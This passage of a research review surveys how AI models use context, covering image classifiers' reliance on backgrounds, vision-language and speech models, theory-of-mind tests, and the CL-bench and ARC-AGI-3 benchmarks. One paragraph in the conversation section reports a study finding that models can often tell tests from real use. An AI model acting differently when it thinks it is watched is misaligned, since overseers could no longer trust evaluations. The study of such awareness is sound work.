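In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) describe a commercial labelling program that ranked "cow" first, with a confidence of 0.99, for a cow on an Alpine pasture. For two photographs of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among its first five labels.

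In their main experiment, Beery and her colleagues used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off. Because the camera never moves, the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. They used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on 13,553 images from ten of the sites, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten sites and on images from nine new sites. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap.

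The team also cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background and cut error rates by more than half, to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The classifier's error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so some of the difficulty must come from things that cropping leaves in, such as lighting, camera angle and the scenery at the edges of the box.

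#### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) isolated the effect of the background more directly. They grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test pictures in each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from a picture of the same class, so a bird might move from one branch to another. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

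The random background lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on the whole of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for models trained only on the nine classes. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 96.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 82.3% with a background of the same class and 76.3% with a random one. Replacing the background with one of the same class therefore lowered its accuracy by 13.9 points, and using a random one instead lowered it by a further 6.

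Models trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, still named the correct class 40 to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead. This worst-case result shows how easily someone could fool the classifier on purpose, but it is little evidence of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. The more accurate models of the time depended less on backgrounds, which gave some reason to expect the problem to fade.

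Image classifiers still depend on context. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairings from closely related to unrelated. All 35 models they tested lost accuracy as the background became less related, with a drop of 9 to 19 points between the most and least related pairings. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, followed the same pattern. The ranking is based on how similar the classes look to classifiers. Distances based on dictionaries or word meanings gave different curves, so the decline may not hold for every kind of relatedness. Some backgrounds, more often those with people's belongings or buildings, made unrelated objects easier to recognise.

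Bersch and colleagues also examined how these mistakes arise inside one model. The model divides a picture into patches and combines information from them into a single summary, which determines the label. In some of the errors, many patches pointed to the right object, but the background outweighed it in the summary. A simple correction that went back to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to study it.

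Wildlife researchers have mostly dealt with the problem by engineering. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes the now-standard arrangement, in which one program finds the animal and a second names the species from a cropped image. Fergus adapted an open model to British wildlife and tested it on volunteers' photographs, after removing every sequence that overlapped with his training archive. The newer of his two versions got 90.6% right. He gives no matching score for familiar sites, so this does not show that the gap has closed. It does show that a classifier can be useful in new places when another program removes most of the background, but not that a model has learned to discount the background on its own.

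#### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, learn from much larger and more varied collections than the older classifiers. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested whether that had solved the problem. In a small trial, they took 50 easy questions about whether an object was in a photograph, then asked about a different object in the same photograph. For a picture of a baseball field, a question about a baseball bat became one about a less expected object, a large vehicle. Half the new questions were about absent objects that the scene would suggest, such as a sheep in a field that held only a cow. GPT-5's score fell from 100 to 60.8 out of 100, where random guessing would score about 50. The scores of three smaller models fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58.

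Li and colleagues argue that the drop cannot come from visual difficulty because the photographs are identical, but the objects differ, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be harder to see than the bat. The small trial also had only 50 questions, so its margin of error is more than ten points either way. The full test is more informative because it has 2,000 questions and the team compared its results with those on an older test for objects of similar size. GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects on the older test and 84.3% on the new one. For medium objects the figures were 88.5% and 71.7%, and for small ones 78.2% and 67.9%. An unexpected setting therefore seems to lower GPT-5's score by about 10 to 17 points, far less than the 40-point drop in the small trial.

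GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects that were present, including a prominent train in an office. It also reported 11% of the absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a ball on a baseball field.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading features in existing tests. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model says that it is raining. The team began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which they could trace the mistake to such a feature. They generated ten new pictures for each. OpenAI's o3 got 50.0% of these right, against 85.5% for ordinary questions from the same sources and 40.7% for guessing.

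The team kept only features that had lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points, so the gap shows how severe the problem can be, not how common it is. Human reviewers had confirmed this kind of explanation for 194 of GPT-4o's errors, fewer than 2%. The true share could be higher, because GPT-4o itself did the first round of sorting. But ordinary photographs mostly show things where people expect them, so a model can depend heavily on the setting and seldom make errors because of it.

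| Test | System | Expected or ordinary setting | Misleading or unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues, animals at known and new sites | Classifier, 2018 | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, same-class and random backgrounds | ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Li and colleagues, large objects found | GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary and misleading pictures | o3 | 85.5% | 50.0% |

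The rows show that the fault found in classifiers persists in models that can discuss a picture. They cannot show a trend, because each team chose its difficult cases differently.

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to newer systems, with eight main models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It uses 300 pairs of realistic images that differ in one detail, such as a hand with five fingers and a hand with six. The researchers asked each model the same question about each picture separately. If a model is right about the normal hand and wrong about the strange one, it is unlikely to have failed because it can't make out fingers. In the multiple-choice version, one of the three wrong answers is the one common sense would suggest, so a model making random mistakes would choose it in about a third of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that even strong models frequently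 gave the common-sense answer. The misleading context here is more what the model has learned about hands than the background of the picture.

To test how scenes affect object recognition, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, replaced objects in photographs with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly, and asked several small open models to name them. The models named about 80% of the original objects, 50% of the well-fitting replacements and 40% of the moderately or badly fitting ones, so much of the drop came from the replacement rather than the poor fit. When the team covered the scene with visual noise, the worst-fitting objects became easier to name, and more noise helped more. When they put moderate noise over the object instead, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements. This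 would be expected if the models rely on the scene when they cannot see the object.

Other experiments also show that the background can lower accuracy, though not for every model. In Vo, Dang and colleagues' *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models counted things such as the stripes on an altered Adidas logo, and removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an open model, recognised 62% of objects in their scenes and 71% with the scene removed. InternVL, another open model, recognised objects better with the scene present.

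People also find objects harder to recognise in odd places, and none of these teams reports how accurately people answered the same questions under the same conditions. The results therefore don't show that models depend on the setting more than people do in every case. Still, when Li's team checked 300 of its questions by hand, it found errors in only 2%, so a careful person could see the objects.

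Training can reduce this fault but can also lower overall performance. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on their misleading pictures, its accuracy on kinds of misleading feature that were not in the training data rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%. Similarly, Xiao's team found in 2020 that training on random backgrounds made a classifier more robust but less accurate on unaltered photographs. Part of a model's ordinary image-recognition score therefore seems to come from using the background. This is sensible when new pictures resemble the training pictures, but it means that a rising score does not by itself show that a model has become better at recognising objects.

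### Speech

Speech recognisers also have to combine the audio with predictions about which words are likely. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Two studies from 2026 gave recognisers extra written information and got nearly opposite results.

#### Telling a model about the speaker

A human listener who knew how a person's condition affected their speech might follow them more easily. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same is true of audio-language models, which accept a recording together with written instructions. The speakers had dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech, along with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis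 (ALS), cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Each of ten models transcribed 11,218 recordings with no information about the speaker, with a diagnosis, and with progressively fuller clinical profiles that included a specialist's ratings of, for example, how imprecise the consonants were.

The information made almost no difference to four models, which made between 0.6 fewer and 0.7 more errors per hundred words. Five models got worse. The worst affected, a version of Google's Gemma 4 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, made about 20 more errors per hundred words because its reasoning grew with the prompt and left too little room for the transcript. The tenth model, Audio Flamingo 3, went from 49.5 errors per hundred words to about 16.2, but only because the longer prompt made the task clear. Without instructions, it had often described the recording instead of transcribing it.

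The team then gave two models the profile of a different speaker. There was no important difference in performance between the wrong profile and the right one. Unrelated text of the same length did almost as much damage, and extra instructions of that length did the least. By the standard set out at the start of this section, the models ignored the content of the added context and performed worse because it was there.

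Moure and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of similar examples in training, and they tried adding some. Further training on recordings alone reduced the error rate of one model, Voxtral-Small, from 0.139 to 0.067. Training on both recordings and clinical profiles reduced it to 0.066, so nearly all the benefit came from the additional dysarthric speech. The profiles no longer increased errors, but for this model a wrong profile still worked as well as a right one. A smaller Gemma model made about 0.4 fewer errors per hundred words with the right profile under two conditions.

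Profiles helped most on the hardest recordings, and for speakers with Down syndrome the model trained with profiles made 7.1% fewer errors than the model trained on recordings alone. The team takes this as evidence that the profiles contain useful information. They may, but wrong profiles worked equally well overall, so the extra training could instead have changed how the model handles difficult speech, regardless of the profile's content.

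#### Telling a model which words to expect

Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, added two components to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each uses a supplied list of rare words, such as names, acronyms and product names. The first component checks at each step whether any item on the list is relevant and, if so, uses the best match. The second treats each item as a new word that Whisper can output whole. The researchers trained both with lists that included irrelevant words.

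When the list held only the rare words spoken in the recording, the first component cut errors on those words by 37 to 70%, depending on the test set, and the second cut them by 48 to 88%. The gains were smallest on recordings of companies' earnings calls and largest on YouTube videos, where the error rate on rare words fell from 48.1% to 5.7%. Errors on other words hardly changed, and since the rare words are few, the overall error rate on the videos fell only from 5.8% to 4.9%.

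A list of exactly the words a speaker will use makes the test easier than real use, because nobody knows those words in advance. Huber and Waibel therefore added as many as 250 irrelevant words to the list. They also tested three speech language models, which received the list as part of an ordinary prompt.

| System, error rate on rare words in YouTube videos | No list | Only the right words | Right words and 250 others |
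|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, first component | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Whisper, second component | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

When the list contained only the right words, Qwen3-Omni and VibeVoice-ASR made slightly fewer errors than either special component, while Qwen3-ASR made more than both. All three speech language models lost much of the benefit when the right words were mixed in with many others. They also did better when the right word came early in the prompt, although the order of the list carries no information. When the list contained 250 words and none of the right ones, the second special component raised errors on rare words in the earnings calls from 18.7% to 29.0%, mostly by inserting words nobody had said.

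#### Why the two results differ

The choice of model cannot fully explain the difference in results, because both studies tested Qwen3-Omni. Clinical information made almost no difference to its performance, whereas a clean word list removed about 90% of its errors on rare words in the videos.

The two kinds of context differ most in how they bear on the answer. Suppose a speaker mentions a medicine called Zentrivo, which sounds to the recogniser like "centre evo". If "Zentrivo" is on the list, the model only has to match the sound to the spelling and copy the word, which is close to looking it up. A note that the speaker's voice is strongly nasal contains no candidate words. To use it, the model would have to infer that the nasal voice may make this person's "b" sound like "m", and so consider "bat" where the word seems to be "mat", but only if the sentence left room for doubt.

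The recording may also contain most of what the profile describes. A model can detect from the audio that a voice is nasal or slow, so a profile that says so adds little, but it can't get the spelling of an unfamiliar name that way. Training matters as well, since the Whisper components and at least one of the speech models had trained with word lists. But Voxtral-Small trained with clinical profiles and still did not distinguish correct profiles from incorrect ones, so training alone, or at least that amount of it, was not enough.

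Speech recognisers can also use the rest of a recording as context. Most process speech in pieces of less than 30 seconds. In *Beyond the Utterance*, Flynn and Ragni (2026) trained models on ten different lengths, from ten seconds to an hour, and controlled for the advantage longer pieces get from having fewer cut edges. More surrounding audio kept reducing errors up to 21.8 minutes, by as much as 14.2% compared with the short-context model. It helped most when the recordings were unlike the training material. On familiar kinds of recording, there was no meaningful gain beyond 20 to 82 seconds. The models used both the sound and the words of distant passages, although Flynn and Ragni call their linguistic understanding of the context "fairly simplistic". The models do use context, but they could adjust to a voice and to recurring words over twenty minutes without following what the conversation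 is about.

### Conversation

Pragmatic inference, or working out what nobody has stated, matters most in conversation. The broadest comparison with people is still *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which James Strachan and colleagues published in 2024. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tests that psychologists use on people, covering hints, irony, false beliefs, misdirection and social blunders, and compared the answers with those of 1,907 people. To guard against memorised answers, they also wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones but different content.

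GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of understanding hints, irony and false beliefs, but worse at recognising social blunders. In a typical story, a visitor tells a friend that her curtains are horrible, without knowing that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not give enough information. When asked instead whether the visitor more likely knew or did not know, it answered correctly, so it could make the inference but tended not to state it in reply to the first question.

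Llama 2 beat the human participants on blunders. But when the team altered the stories to vary how likely it was that the speaker knew, Llama 2 leaned towards saying that the speaker did not know, which is the right answer in every real blunder. Only the altered stories revealed that Llama 2 lacked the ability being tested, despite its high score, and that GPT-4 had this ability even though it scored low.

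In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed how much small changes to a story can affect a model's answer. In a standard false-belief story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Someone who cannot see inside reads the label, so the right answer is that she expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. The story's familiar outline led the model to the wrong answer, much as a baseball field suggests a ball.

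Michal Kosinski built this kind of check into the scoring in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of his 40 tasks combined a story about a false belief, three close variants in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model earned credit only if it got all eight right, so one that always attributed a false belief would score zero. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level earlier studies had found in six-year-old children. Its scores on single stories were nearly perfect, and the drop from those scores resembles the drop from single sentences to pairs in the Winograd tests.

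Models are also better at identifying what someone believes than at using that belief to predict or judge behaviour. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tested models on short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a closed tin of mouldy crisps. Models could usually say that the shopper did not know about the mould. They were much less reliable when asked what she would do next, and worse again at judging whether her behaviour was reasonable. A person who understood that she didn't know about the mould would find all three questions easy. When models answered the first question correctly but failed the later ones, they had identified the relevant context but not used it.

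All of these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. Hendrycks and his colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind, which suggests further progress, but theory of mind was a small part of a much wider test. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues still found large gaps in the available tests of social cognition.

Written stories also make the listener's work easier, because they state who is present and what each person can see. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) examines words whose correct use depends on the speaker's point of view, such as "mine" and "yours". These words were harder than ordinary vocabulary for people, and harder still for models that handle both pictures and text. In a separate check, GPT-4o identified only 37.5% of the objects in the pictures made for people, so the team gave the models a version in pictures and text, in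 which GPT-4o identified all of them. Misreading the scenes is therefore unlikely to explain the models' difficulty in choosing words to suit a point of view.

Models can also recognise, to some extent, whether a conversation is a test or real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. They scored how well models and people could tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

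## Can current systems learn from a context that is new to them?

Current models learn a good deal from material they have never seen, but they seldom apply all of it correctly in a single answer. On CL-bench, a test built from invented laws, games and manuals, the best of ten models fully solved 23.7% of the tasks in February 2026. In a later run, the same model met about three quarters of the individual requirements. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, the best comparable score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Much of the contrast between the two tests comes from how they are marked, what feedback the system gets and which models were tested.

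### CL-bench

A model that answers a question about French law may have learned it in training. To rule this out, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 contexts for the benchmark CL-bench. Some experts invented the whole context, such as the laws and past cases of a fictional country. Others altered real events or scientific definitions, or used obscure and very recent documents. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks, about half of which depend on the answer to an earlier task. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and contain everything the model needs.

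The experts also wrote 31,607 rubrics, an average of 16.6 per task. Each rubric is a yes-or-no requirement, for example that the answer gives a certain figure. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every rubric, and the solving rate is the share of tasks solved. GPT-5.1 marks the answers. People checked its marking of 100 answers and found it right more than 90% of the time.

In one task, the context is the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the function was missing and refused, as its instructions required, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone should fly where. The answer met two of the four rubrics, so the task counted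 as unsolved.

| What the context contains | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as the law of an invented country | 663 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Rules, such as those of a new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Data or a simulated environment | 199 | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| All | 1,899 | 23.7% | 17.2% |

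Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, fewer than its predecessor GPT-5.1, because it more often failed to follow a chain of causes or broke a constraint stated in the material. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

To check that the tasks depend on the contexts, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of them, so the model was not mostly answering from memory. The result is weaker evidence that all of the knowledge was new, because a context often also contains rules for setting out the answer, and a model that already knew the subject would still fail without those rules.

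#### What the models found hard

Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws from data is harder for models than applying stated rules, and models averaged only 11.8% in the category of data and simulations. But results varied by type of task. With experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, more than either model solved overall. Observational data (16.8% for GPT-5.1) and simulated environments (under 11% for most models) lowered the average. These results do not support the conclusion that models are generally weak at finding laws, though the differences between task types are uncertain because the whole category has only 199 tasks.

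Results also depended on the form of the knowledge. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying the right provision in a set of regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse at giving legal advice about a complicated situation, where they had to decide which facts and principles mattered. Such tasks raise a milder form of the problem of relevance that Dreyfus described, because somebody has already gathered the material.

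Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could contain several types. Depending on the model, 55 to 66% of failed answers ignored something relevant in the context, 60 to 66% misread or misapplied something, and 33 to 46% broke a formatting instruction. The stronger models ignored less of the context than the weaker ones but misused it about as often. Most models also did worse with longer contexts, solving 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5 to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000.

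#### Missing comparisons

CL-bench has no human baseline. The experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers, and people without any background might not be able to follow the material. Dou and colleagues suggest testing novices who get a fixed time to study each context. Until somebody does this, a score of 23.7% cannot show that models learn from new material less well than people do, since a careful person might also miss one requirement out of 16.

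The ranking may have changed since February, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its CL-bench results from a public leaderboard that can change. In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of context learning, still gave 28.1% as the best reported result. GPT-5.1 had achieved it with the help of a special procedure.

### CL-bench Life

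In April 2026 Dou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench Life*, introduced a companion test that uses the kind of material people accumulate in everyday life, which is less well organised than manuals and statutes. It has 405 tasks in three equal groups. One uses conversations and online discussions, another uses scattered notes and revision records, and the third uses logs of activities such as games, spending and exercise. The marking is again all or nothing, with an average of 13.2 rubrics per task.

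GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of the tasks with the contexts and 1.7% without them. The average of ten models was 13.8% with the contexts. The best models solved around 30% of the tasks based on group conversations and on game logs. No model solved more than 10.4% of those based on long-term personal records such as workout diaries, where the answer depends on an unstated trend across many entries.

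In one task, a user whose income has fallen gives the model four months of bank statements and asks which recurring expense is hurting her savings most. GPT-5.4 correctly identified her spending at convenience stores and compared it with her savings goal. But it got every monthly total wrong, partly by counting cash withdrawals at the stores as purchases, so she could not rely on the answer.

In group conversations, the most common cause of error was confusion about who had authority or responsibility, ahead of attributing remarks to the wrong speaker. In a work channel run by three people, Gemini 3.1 Pro took Alice, who had created the channel and written its rules, for the senior person, but Clara made the final decisions. These tasks combine context learning with pragmatic inference, two of the abilities that make up "recognising context".

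Depending on the model, 76 to 84% of failed answers misused the context and 35 to 45% ignored some of it. The models therefore usually found relevant material but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Length was less of a problem than on CL-bench, and GPT-5.4 did best (23.1%) on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. *CL-bench Life* also ran five models repeatedly on 50 of the tasks. The chance of at least one success stopped rising much after eight attempts, while the chance that every attempt succeeded fell sharply with more attempts. A model that can solve one of these tasks therefore often fails it on other attempts.

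Qi and colleagues later gave all 405 tasks to four other models, all newer than GPT-5.4 except GLM-5. When the models answered directly, Kimi K3 solved 19.0%, Grok 4.7 solved 17.5%, GPT-6-Luna 12.1% and GLM-5 9.9%, an average of 14.6%. None beat GPT-5.4's score. This shows that newer models do not automatically do better on this test, but not that progress has stopped, because the four did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

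### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

Strict marking lowers these scores considerably. If an answer has a 0.9 probability of meeting each of 16.6 rubrics, independently of the others, the probability that it meets all of them is 0.9^16.6, or about 17%. This is almost exactly the average solving rate on CL-bench, so models could be getting about 90% of the details right if these assumptions hold.

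Direct measurements do not support this. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the rubrics on CL-bench and solved 22.6% of the tasks. On CL-bench Life, the four models that Qi and colleagues tested met 69.9% of the rubrics. If the rubrics were independent, either rubric score would imply that about 1% of tasks were solved.

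| Test | Rubrics met | Rubrics per task | Solved if independent | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 16.6 | 1% | 22.6% |
| CL-bench Life, Qi and colleagues' four models | 69.9% | 13.2 | 1% | 14.6% |

The failures therefore seem to cluster, so that a model gets everything right on some tasks and misses many rubrics on others. This could happen if some contexts are easier than others, or if one mistake spoils several parts of an answer. For example, counting cash withdrawals as purchases would make all four monthly totals wrong.

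Part of the gap arises because the calculation treats every task as having the average number of rubrics, while the number on CL-bench Life runs from 2 to 40. An answer with an independent 70% chance of meeting each rubric has a 49% chance of solving a task with two rubrics. If 40% of the tasks had 6 rubrics and the other 60% had 18, the average would still be 13.2, but the predicted solving rate would be about 5% instead of 1%. Failures probably do cluster, but less than the simple calculation suggests.

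#### Are the failures near misses?

GPT-5.1's failed answers missed about a third of their rubrics on average, though Zhong and colleagues describe most of them as near misses. The model met an average of 71.9% of the rubrics per task, but this includes the solved tasks, which all have 100%, so the failed tasks must have averaged about 64%. It missed exactly one rubric in 281 tasks, about a fifth of those it failed. Counting these as solved would raise its score from 22.6% to about 37%.

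If an answer on CL-bench Life had to meet only 60% of its rubrics, GPT-5.4 would pass about 77% of the tasks instead of 19%, but the models would rank in much the same order. The solving rate is therefore a reasonable way to compare models and a poor measure of how much of the material a model has learned.

How much a missed rubric matters depends on the task. A flight plan without airspace clearance is useless even if everything else is right. In another CL-bench task, the context recorded an electron's position as it spiralled through a magnetic field, and the user asked at what angle it had entered. GPT-5.2 gave the correct angle but failed because it had not explained its assumption about the field's direction or stated the units of the positions. Its instructions asked for a justification, so the mark is defensible, but this failure is not evidence that the model could not learn from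 the data.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies mistakes in marking. If GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 1% of the rubrics that an answer had met, an answer that met all its rubrics (16.6 on average) would fail about 15% of the time.

### Requirements that the request leaves out

Some of the missed requirements are easy to overlook because they appear only in the context. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks a model to find anomalies in a stream of events. A rule deep in 40,000 tokens of documentation requires a particular warning label when an event number is skipped. A model that spots the missing number but does not use the label fails.

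In a classification of the CL-bench rubrics, at least 55% checked whether the answer followed a local rule about form, procedure or completeness, 23% checked its factual content, and the rest were unclear. Three quarters of the local rules could not be inferred from the request, but nearly all could be traced to the context. None of the twelve existing methods tested, several of which retrieve or reorganise the relevant passages, improved on giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by as much as one percentage point. Finding the right passages therefore does not seem to have been the main difficulty.

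They then developed a procedure of their own:

1. The model reads the task and the context and lists everything that a correct answer must satisfy.
2. It writes an answer with this list in front of it.
3. It checks the answer against each item on the list.
4. It repairs the parts that failed the check.

The model never sees the rubrics for the task, though it sees examples of such lists from other tasks. With this procedure, GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of CL-bench, up from 22.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.3%, up from 16.1%. The list on its own raised GPT-5.1's score to 26.1%. A list from a different task lowered it to 19.8%, so the benefit did not come simply from more text or more time to think.

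Zhong and colleagues conclude that finding local rules is a key bottleneck. Two of their results limit that conclusion. Without the procedure, GPT-5.1 met 76.7% of the rubrics about local rules and 73.4% of those about content, so it was no worse at following local rules than at getting the facts right. With the procedure, its own list at least partly covered 83% of the rubrics it still failed, so in those cases the model had written down the requirement, or something close to it, but did not meet it.

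#### Asking questions first

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern on CL-bench Life. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and says they are not comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better. All four models answered in chess notation.

Qi and colleagues counted a requirement as stated if the user's final request contained at least 60% of the content words in its rubric, such as names, numbers and longer words. The models met 81% of the stated requirements and 67% of the others, which made up 82% of the total.

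However, word overlap is a crude measure of what a request leaves out. One rubric requires the correct gold total for each of ten players at a certain point in a game. Even a request for exactly these totals would not contain the numbers, so the rule could classify the rubric as unstated. Some of the difference between 81% and 67% may therefore come from the difficulty of working out the answers rather than from overlooked wishes.

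Their procedure has the model turn the request into a checklist of requirements and a set of questions about the context, such as which records meet the user's criterion. A program removes any item that the user's words do not support. The model then writes its answer, goes through the same questions again with quotations as evidence, and corrects any errors. The average solving rate rose from 14.6% to 21.0%, but the procedure used about five times as many tokens. With it, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 solved the chess task.

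A breakdown for GPT-6-Luna suggests that much of the gain came from fixed advice that the procedure includes alongside the questions. The advice is the same for every task: read everything relevant, including later corrections; give specifics; include every qualifying item; commit to a verdict; and show the figures behind every total. This advice alone raised GPT-6-Luna's score from 12.1% to 17.0%. Adding the checklist and questions raised it to 18.8%. The final check and repair then lowered it to 16.5%, though across the four models this step's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

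#### Studying the context first

In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model study a context before it receives any real task. One copy of the model writes practice tasks and rubrics, a second tries to solve the tasks, and a third marks the answers. Further copies look for patterns in the failures and turn them into written notes. The copy that sets the tasks also gets notes, so the practice keeps getting harder. This can lead to extreme tasks and overly specialised notes. The method therefore retests earlier versions of the notes on a sample of easy and hard tasks and keeps the version that does best on both.

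| Method | Model | Test | Direct | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List requirements, check and repair | GPT-5.1 | CL-bench | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Practise on the context and take notes | GPT-5.1 | CL-bench | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| Ask questions, check and repair | Kimi K3 | CL-bench Life | 19.0% | 24.7% |
| Ask questions, check and repair | Grok 4.7 | CL-bench Life | 17.5% | 28.4% |
| Ask questions, check and repair | GLM-5 | CL-bench Life | 9.9% | 14.3% |
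| Ask questions, check and repair | GPT-6-Luna | CL-bench Life | 12.1% | 16.5% |

The two direct scores for GPT-5.1 differ because the teams ran the test separately. When Qi and colleagues tried the practice method on CL-bench Life, it used between 2.4 and 3.1 million tokens per task, compared with about 25,000 for a direct answer.

These methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and give it no new information about the context. If a model solves a task only with one of them, its earlier failure therefore cannot have been due to a simple inability to learn what the task required. But even the best combination of methods left more than 70% of the tasks unsolved, so overlooked requirements do not explain most of the failures. The evidence better fits unreliable application, in which models learn much of the new material but misapply some part of it. Each answer has to satisfy a dozen or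 more conditions and scoring is strict, so these errors lead to very low solving rates. Some failures may still reflect an inability to learn, especially on long records where the model has to find a pattern for itself, but current tests cannot separate those from unreliable application.

### Learning from one task to the next

In both CL-bench tests, the model gets all of its material at the start and never finds out whether its answers were right. But people often learn by doing a job repeatedly and noticing what works. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which researchers at Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin–Madison helped lead, tests this kind of learning with six sequences of related tasks, 301 tasks in all. In one sequence, the system plays poker against an opponent whose fixed strategy has weaknesses. In another, it answers questions about an unfamiliar database whose structure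 changes along the way.

Each system goes through a sequence of tasks twice, once keeping what it has learned and once starting afresh with every task. The difference between the two results is its gain from experience, scaled so that 1 would mean reaching a reference ceiling. All twelve systems on the leaderboard had a positive average gain, from 0.036 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.241 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So the systems did learn from experience, but even the best closed only about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling.

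Leaving the earlier tasks in the model's input worked as well as any more elaborate method. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 0.189 this way, compared with 0.148 with a separate memory program and 0.104 with a notepad. None of the systems used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, and human performance on some of the tasks is still being measured.

### ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gains have come on a test in which the system has to learn by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, described this test, the new version of the puzzles, in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In earlier versions, a system saw a few solved examples of a puzzle and had to solve another of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player isn't told the rules, the controls or the goal, and has to work them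 out by trying things and watching what happens.

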